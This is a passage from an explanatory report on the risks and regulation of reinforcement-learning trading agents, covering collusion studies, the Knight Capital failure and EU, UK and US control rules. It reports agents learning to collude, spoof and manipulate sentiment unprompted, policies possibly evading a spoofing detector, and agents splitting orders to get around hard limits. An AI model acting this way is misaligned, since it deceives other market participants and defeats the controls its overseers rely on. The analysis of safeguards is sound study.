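The experiments took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that is between three and about 8,500 years. Newer algorithms are much faster, and Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that one could learn to collude within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But the simulated demand had no noise, so a program could learn much more from each period than it could on an exchange.

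Firms can also train policies in a simulator, where billions of periods take only computing time. Dou and colleagues say hedge funds already train execution policies this way. The policies would then meet unfamiliar rivals on launch, and collusion holds up poorly when they do. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs with learning switched off, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way up to the joint-profit price. Calvano and colleagues swapped partners but left learning on, and collusion partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods. A policy that keeps learning after launch is therefore a greater concern than one that stays fixed.

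Another objection is that the competing programs were too alike, since they used the same algorithm and settings in Dou and colleagues' main experiments. The researchers reply that real firms may build on the same models or buy from the same supplier. They also argue that no firm would upgrade its algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall. The second argument is less convincing, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until its rivals did the same, just as the first trader to buy 4,000 units does.

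Results also depend on how the programs learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite research in which short-sighted programs reached competitive prices once they updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not only the one they did. Dou and colleagues object that this requires detailed knowledge of the market. But replaying recorded data is a rough substitute for that knowledge. The 2006 execution study tested every possible order on the same records, so one unlucky result could not have ended its testing of large orders.

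The markets are simple too, with two traders who know an asset's exact value. But similar effects appear in other models. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers trained with deep RL settled on spreads wider than the competitive level.

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, which are profits above the competitive level and a chance for each trader to gain in the short term at the others' expense. Brown's objection matters in court, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but investors lose money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

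The field evidence comes from other markets. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) cites studies of German petrol stations and online retail. Petrol stations watch the posted prices of a few local rivals, so their market is much closer to Calvano and colleagues' than to a stock exchange. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (July 2026) still described the real-world threat as debated and the evidence as mixed.

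### Learning to spoof

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone trades with them. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares and the best bid is $50.00. The trader places bids for 5,000 more at $49.98. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $50.03. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at that price, making an extra $30, and cancels the false bids.

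Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used RL to model what encourages traders to manipulate markets. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a policy would learn to spoof by accident. Byrd simulated about a thousand traders in ABIDES, the simulator also used in Hafsi and Vittori's execution study. Ten of them traded at high speed and predicted price moves from orders waiting to be filled, which made them easy to deceive.

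Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector. The detector scores each sequence of 20 consecutive actions from 0 to 1. It needed only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its direction (buy or sell). In a test on half a million sequences, it made 37 mistakes.

Byrd then trained a Q-learning policy to maximise trading profit. The reward had no term for spoofing. The policy could buy immediately, sell, place bids slightly below the market price, and move or cancel those bids. A restricted version could only buy immediately, sell or wait.

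Two more versions used the detector. *Reward shaping* multiplies the profit from each trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as $10. *Action reranking* scores each possible next action and makes the agent less likely to choose suspicious ones.

| Policy | Average daily profit | Detector score | Result for high-speed traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
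| RL, restricted actions | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| RL, all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| RL with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| RL with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted policy had learned to spoof. Its profit also varied with order size, averaging $120,997 a day when orders were smaller.

Byrd concludes that the guided policies made good profits without spoofing, but the table gives some reason for doubt. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the high-speed traders lost about 50 times as much to them. Some of that may be legitimate skill, since these policies had more actions available, but they may also have found ways to mislead other traders that the detector had not been trained on. Byrd treats a low score as the absence of spoofing, and acknowledges that the method can only prevent what the detector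 recognises.

Reward shaping is also a penalty, so it has the weakness shown in the cold-store example. Even if every profit from spoofing got a score of 0.99, and so was cut by 99%, the unrestricted policy's $61,764 would still count as $618, more than the restricted policy earned without spoofing. Removing the ability to place and cancel waiting orders prevented spoofing, but a market maker could not operate without that ability.

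Trading agents can learn to manipulate social media sentiment as well as order books. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an RL trader that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The RL trader learned to mislead another trader that followed sentiment there, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### The problem of intent

Byrd explains that the US Commodity Exchange Act includes the intent to cancel an order in its definition of spoofing. Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the act, reckless trading isn't enough to count as spoofing. A developer who tried to train an honest policy but got one that spoofs may therefore not have broken this rule.

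Intent is hard to find in the policy itself. A Q-table might show that placing a bid now and cancelling it later has a high value, but not why. Orders don't reliably show intent either, because honest market makers cancel constantly as prices move. With a human trader, investigators can look for a message that reveals the plan.

An investigator could also run the policy in a simulator among traders who ignore waiting orders. If the policy's profit disappears, the false bids were probably making money by changing other traders' behaviour. That would show how the policy makes money, but not what anyone intended. It is easier to establish what people knew. If a firm's own detector flags a policy every day and the firm keeps running it, the firm can no longer call the result an accident.

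The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and an investigator can test whether an order does this.

### When traders follow each other

Agents can make a market less stable without colluding or manipulating if they all react in the same way. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) trained three types of RL trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. An "arbitrageur" lost reward for volatility and frequent trading. A "manipulator" gained reward for frequent trading and had a short horizon. A "herd-follower" gained reward for holding more after prices rose and less after they fell.

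The team counted an hour as stressed if a trader's own return was below −2%. Herd-followers had the most stressed episodes, though these were short, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns where they traded, although their returns were the most volatile. The team concludes that regulators should target particular behaviour instead of limiting volatility or turnover for everyone.

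These results can't show how such traders affect a market, because each one trained alone and its trades never moved the price. The "manipulator" could not place false orders and was just a frequent trader. The findings also come from one training run per configuration and from looking at charts. Two of the arbitrageurs learned to hold nothing.

A follow-up, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, adds the missing effect in a mathematical model. Each period's return is

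$$r_t = \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(r_{t-1}) + \text{news}$$

where $\beta$ is positive if herd-followers dominate and negative if most traders bet against the last move. Suppose $\beta$ is as large as the standard deviation of the news. In a herding market, a fall has an 84% chance of leading to another fall, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. In the opposite market, the chance is 16% and a run lasts 1.2 periods. Yet the two markets have exactly the same volatility and the same number of falls.

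This reverses the impression from the first study. A herd-follower is under stress only briefly because it sells as soon as the price drops, but its selling prolongs the market's stress. In the model, traders who seek profit make things worse because they can profit from betting with a predictable herd but never from betting against it. Market makers can steady the price, but they all leave at the same time when enough money follows the herd.

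The cryptocurrency data show little of this. Returns in one hour barely predicted returns in the next, and episodes of market stress lasted about 1.1 hours on average. The model describes what could happen if many more traders used such policies.

Language models may herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee, at the US Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat an experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). But agents that don't copy each other can still make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can correct naive traders' errors if those errors are independent, which may not be true of agents that share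 data or a model.

### What officials have said

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that traders based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks, collude or manipulate prices. Hall's proposed safeguards included testing these traders alongside other agents, setting tight risk limits and training them to follow market rules.

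The committee discussed these concerns in its April 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus*. It said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, and that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler made the stronger claim, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperated without human input. Published research doesn't yet support this claim for learning agents. The SEC has approved an order type at the Nasdaq exchange that uses RL, so it doesn't treat the technique itself as unacceptable.

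### Possible remedies

Penalties in the reward are better suited to preventing spoofing than collusion, because a developer can train a detector on examples of spoofing. A colluding trader's orders look harmless. In the two-trader example, the only sign of collusion is that each trader buys 3,000 units when it could have bought 4,000, and a cautious trader might do the same.

Testing a policy with other agents is more promising. A firm can pair it with unfamiliar partners, force one of them to deviate and calculate whether a better response exists, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) proposes order books made up entirely of RL traders for testing strategies. The result of such a test applies to one version of a policy and one set of rivals, so a firm would have to repeat the test after retraining. The test also can't reproduce competitors' secret algorithms.

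A regulator might instead limit what a policy can remember. That worked in Dou and colleagues' quiet market, but they warn that simpler algorithms may be more likely to give up on large orders, which produces the other kind of collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment in which shorter memory backfired in another way, as programs that knew only their own last price kept colluding when they met new partners.

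Evidence is mixed on whether using varied models reduces collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents began colluding after 195 rounds on average, while a language model and a Q-learning program did not collude in any of ten runs. Those runs stopped at 1,000 rounds, which is very short for Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion. Agents with different data and models should still be less likely to make the same mistake at once.

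Surveillance can detect some of these effects from prices alone. Counting how often a price move follows another in the same direction distinguishes Aldridge's two markets, which volatility does not. If the herding effect is a tenth as large as the news, about 2,700 observations are enough to identify its direction with 95% confidence. That is 16 weeks of hourly cryptocurrency prices, or 45 hours of prices taken every minute if the effect is as strong at that scale. The count doesn't show who is responsible for the herding, and a market can change a good deal in 16 weeks.

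A regulator needs orders labelled by trader to find out who is responsible, but public data doesn't include those labels. Measures of herding among traders exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to live trading by AI agents.

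## The Knight Capital failure and the rules for automated trading

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules written by programmers and did not use RL. The failure was in the parts that pass orders to an exchange, count what has been traded and stop trading when something goes wrong. The case matters for RL because a learned trading policy needs the same kinds of software around it.

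### A router that lost count

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, was an order router that took a customer's order (the *parent*) and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller *child* orders. An RL execution policy such as RBC's Aiden also splits a customer's order into pieces.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it was run.

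Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and Power Peg sends child orders of 100. With a working counter, it stops after three, but without one it keeps sending orders until someone shuts it down.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A flagged order would run the new function on a server with the new code, but would run Power Peg on a server with the old code.

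Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. A staged rollout is supposed to reveal faults while they are small, but the exchange's programme had not started yet, so the new code handled no real customer orders during the early stages.

### The morning of 1 August

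At 8:01 am, Knight's systems began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. Orders for pre-market trading triggered the emails, and 97 went out before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who had understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the market opened.

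When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building in the account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

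Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders now started the same endless loop there.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, at about 10:15, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of those positions. The trades also changed the prices other traders got, for better or worse. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

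The failed repair is a warning for anyone who plans to switch from a learned policy back to the algorithm it replaced. Knight went back to code that it had not used for nine years and had not retested since changing it. A bank that keeps its old execution algorithm as a fallback has to test it whenever the systems around it change, even if the RL policy handles every order.

### The US rule

Twenty-one months earlier, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 against this kind of failure in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers access. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the whole firm. They must also stop orders with a wrong price or size and orders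 that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

Knight's limits failed because they relied on a person to look at the screen, remember the limit, see that the position had passed it and get someone to act. Yet Knight knew how to automate this, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut themselves down when their losses passed a limit.

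A firm-wide limit connected to the router would have greatly reduced the loss. If the position grew steadily, a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. A 7% loss on that position would have been $7 million.

SMARS had one relevant control, which blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. This exempted all 212 orders.

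Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data left over from a weekend drill. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A bank using RL could make the same mistake if it tested how well a policy trades but not what happens when the policy fails.

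Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The violation was the lack of adequate controls, so the SEC would not have needed to show that anyone intended the orders.

### The European and UK rules

The US rule mostly sets goals for a broker's controls, while the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), lists particular controls. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now maintains a separate version. That version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), was last amended in October 2025 and requires the same controls. The table compares these controls with what happened at Knight, which RTS 6 did not cover.

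| Control | What RTS 6 requires | Would it have stopped Knight's orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Block orders outside set prices | Only in shares whose price moved far enough |
| Maximum order size and value | Block unusually large orders | No, the trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Message limit | Prevent an excessive number of orders, changes and cancellations | Probably, at 1,500 trades a second |
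| Execution throttle | Disable a system after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee restarts it | Yes |
| Risk limits | Block orders that threaten the firm's own risk thresholds | Yes |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader and independent risk staff both watch for disorderly trading | Only if they knew how to disconnect the router |
| Kill switch | Cancel any or all waiting orders immediately | Not by itself, because new orders kept coming |

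RTS 6 also requires a plan for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions it leaves behind, because cancelling orders may not be enough. The firm has to know which algorithm sent each order. Otherwise, staff may have to either stop everything or let a faulty policy run while they search for it.

Before launch, a firm has to test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management has to approve the launch. The firm then limits the algorithm's orders and positions, how many products it can trade, and how many venues it can use. In its introduction to the rules, the Commission calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring at this stage, even for an algorithm that has already worked on another exchange.

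Every year, the firm has to review its algorithms and controls and write a validation report. The review includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the slow monitoring screen at Knight. But it mainly tests capacity, and a policy can process the doubled load without delay and still make bad decisions. Testing those decisions requires simulated or recorded market stress, and it is difficult to predict how other traders would react.

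### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some first sent small pilot trades and studied the results closely.

Their testing was more uneven. Some firms tested their algorithms on too narrow a range of market conditions. Others considered the risk of market abuse mostly in checks after trading rather than during testing, when a learned policy that discovered spoofing by itself may already have used it in the market. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations (formal statements by a firm) with two of the ten to make sure they improved.

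In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published more detailed advice in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what national regulators should look for. It followed a 2024 review of firms' controls, which regulators began after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) distinguishes between soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader can override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. The rule against splitting is especially relevant to RL, because a policy trained in a simulator with size limits and rewarded for completing orders could learn to split a blocked order without being told to.

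The briefing therefore asks firms to set limits on parent orders, individual child orders and the running total of child orders. ESMA says the check on the total is meant to prevent loops in the executing algorithm, and Power Peg had lacked this check since 2005.

ESMA also names RL among the technologies that firms should consider when they set their limits. A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, because an algorithm still chose the price, size or timing. A firm that buys its policy from a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions.

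### A runaway RL policy

Suppose a bank uses an RL policy, retrained every month, to sell 100,000 shares for a client at about $50 each. After the latest update, a software fault keeps the policy's count of unsold shares stuck at 100,000, so it sells 500 shares every second and never finishes. The table shows when each control would act if the others were missing and the price stayed at $50. The limits are made up.

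| Control | Limit | When it stops the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one order | 2,000 shares | Never |
| Messages | 100 a second | Never |
| Price collar | 5% from the current price | Never |
| Total of all child orders | 100,000 shares | After 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Execution throttle | 1,000 executions | After 16 minutes 40 seconds, with 500,000 shares sold |
| Value of orders across the firm | $50 million | After 33 minutes 20 seconds, with 1 million shares sold |

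The limit on the total is the only one that stops the policy before it sells more than the client asked for. It needs its own count, because the policy's faulty record still shows 100,000 shares remaining and a limit based on that record would never trigger. RTS 6 requires firms to include orders in their limits as soon as they send them, so a control that waits for reports of completed trades is too slow. For a policy that often cancels and replaces orders, the count also has to subtract each cancellation once the exchange confirms it.

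In reality, the policy's sales would probably push the price down. A collar measured from the current price might still never trigger, because it would move down with the market. A collar measured from the price at the start of the order would stop the policy after a 5% fall, but it would also block legitimate sales on a day when the whole market fell that much.

The firm-wide limit matters more when one fault affects many orders at once. If the same policy handles 200 such orders, it sends $5 million of orders a second and reaches the $50 million limit in ten seconds. Each order is then only a twentieth complete, so none of the limits on individual orders has taken effect.

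### A loss that stays within every limit

Limits on orders don't detect a policy that trades a little worse than it should. Suppose the bank handles 40 orders of $5 million a day, and this month's network costs clients three basis points more per order than the algorithm it replaced. That is $60,000 a day, or about $1.3 million in a month of 21 trading days. None of the orders breaks a limit on size, frequency or price. The clients pay the extra cost, so it doesn't show up as a trading loss for the bank.

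To detect this, the bank has to compare results. US bank regulators have published guidance on such checks since 2011, when they issued a document called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it describes three parts of validating a model:

- An assessment of *conceptual soundness* examines the model's design, data and assumptions. For an execution policy, this would include how the simulator represents market impact.
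- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted and actual trading costs.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when markets, clients or products change.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts independent of the developers examine the model and have enough authority to get it changed. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

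Monthly retraining makes outcomes analysis difficult. Suppose the bank sends half its orders to the new network and half to the old algorithm, and trading costs against the arrival price vary by 50 basis points from order to order. By the formula for comparing execution algorithms, detecting a difference of three basis points takes about 4,360 orders in each group. At 20 orders a day in each group, that takes 218 trading days, or more than ten months, and the bank would have replaced the network ten times by then. With one month's data, the bank could reliably detect only a difference of about ten basis points or more.

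If costs measured against VWAP vary by only ten basis points, the same test needs about 174 orders in each group and takes nine trading days, though it is less informative about market impact. The bank could also keep sending some orders to the old algorithm indefinitely and combine the results from every monthly network. That would show whether the retraining process beats the old algorithm on average, though one bad month could go unnoticed.

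It is unclear whether SR 26-2 covers an RL execution policy. The guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, but it doesn't define the "agentic AI" it excludes, and RL researchers routinely call their policies agents. The regulators excluded such systems because they are new and changing fast, which suggests that they meant language-model agents, since RL research on trade execution is at least 20 years old. The guidance also defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. A network that predicts trading costs clearly fits this definition, while one that directly chooses the next order fits less clearly.

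Even where the guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, says the agencies also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### When retraining counts as a material change

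Under RTS 6, a firm must review any material change to its live trading systems before making it, and record what changed, when, and who made and approved it. A substantial update also needs new tests and approval. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts.

ESMA's briefing strongly suggests that retraining counts as a material change under EU rules. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and it lists "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. Because retraining is meant to alter behaviour, a bank that retrains its network every month would struggle to argue that the algorithm stays the same. The bank should expect to test, approve and record twelve material changes a year.

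A bank might retest only when a new network behaves differently enough from the last one. ESMA warns that a series of small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose the bank retests if the policy's trading speed changes by more than 10%, and each monthly retraining makes it 2% faster. No single retraining triggers a test, but after a year the policy trades 27% faster. If the bank instead compares each network with the last one it fully tested, the fifth retraining triggers a new test.

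A policy that learns continuously is harder to fit into these rules. If a trading policy updated every ten seconds, as DiDi's dispatcher does, it would change 2,340 times in a US trading day, and nobody could approve each change beforehand. A bank would probably have to test and approve a range within which the policy could change, and stop the learning if the policy reached the limit of that range. It therefore matters whether RBC's Aiden keeps learning during live trading, which RBC has not made clear.

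The UK has no equivalent list. Its version of RTS 6 also leaves "material change" undefined, and the FCA's 2025 review doesn't mention retraining. Most, but not all, of the ten firms had written their own definitions. Some firms checked whether staff had wrongly classified material changes as minor, and others required a senior manager to approve every change, however small.

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5 partly because it lacked procedures for the orderly installation of new code. A careless update to a neural network could create the same problem. Suppose last month's network took the spread in cents as its twelfth input, and this month's takes the number of shares on offer. If one of eight servers keeps the old network, it will treat 40,000 shares as a spread of $400. The new network could have passed every test, because the fault lies in the installation. A second person,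 or a program that compares the network file on every server, could find the fault in minutes.

### Ordering software has fewer rules

According to ESMA, the EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's strictest requirements don't apply to it. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to tell them they are dealing with AI, but most of the rules that apply to an execution policy come from financial law.

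The high-risk list that the EU adopted in 2024 doesn't include ordering stock either. It covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of water and electricity supplies. It also covers systems that assign work to people based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, so it could apply to a ride-hailing dispatcher that scores individual drivers.

RTS 6 applies to firms that trade financial instruments, and Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers. No general law in the US, UK or EU appears to require a retailer to test its ordering software before using it, set up a kill switch or report a retrained network. Some industries have narrower rules. For example, EU guidelines call for medicine wholesalers to validate computer systems before use. But while a bank that retrains a policy for a single share has to follow a formal procedure, Alibaba can replace the network behind more than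 a million product-warehouse pairs every six weeks and decide for itself how to test it.

The difference exists because Knight's trades were complete within moments and moved prices for people who had nothing to do with the firm, while a bad stock order takes days or weeks to arrive. The retailer can sometimes cancel the order, and it bears much of the cost. But suppliers can also suffer if they hire staff or buy materials to meet demand that doesn't exist, and no regulator checks the software that placed the order.

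A retailer can still adopt the controls that brokers use. If a faulty network ordered 100 extra units of each of 100,000 products, at $10 a unit, no single order would look unusual, but together they would cost an extra $100 million. A limit on each product would miss this, just as a limit on order size would have missed Knight's 100-share trades. A limit on total weekly spending, enforced by a separate program, would stop the orders before they reached any supplier.
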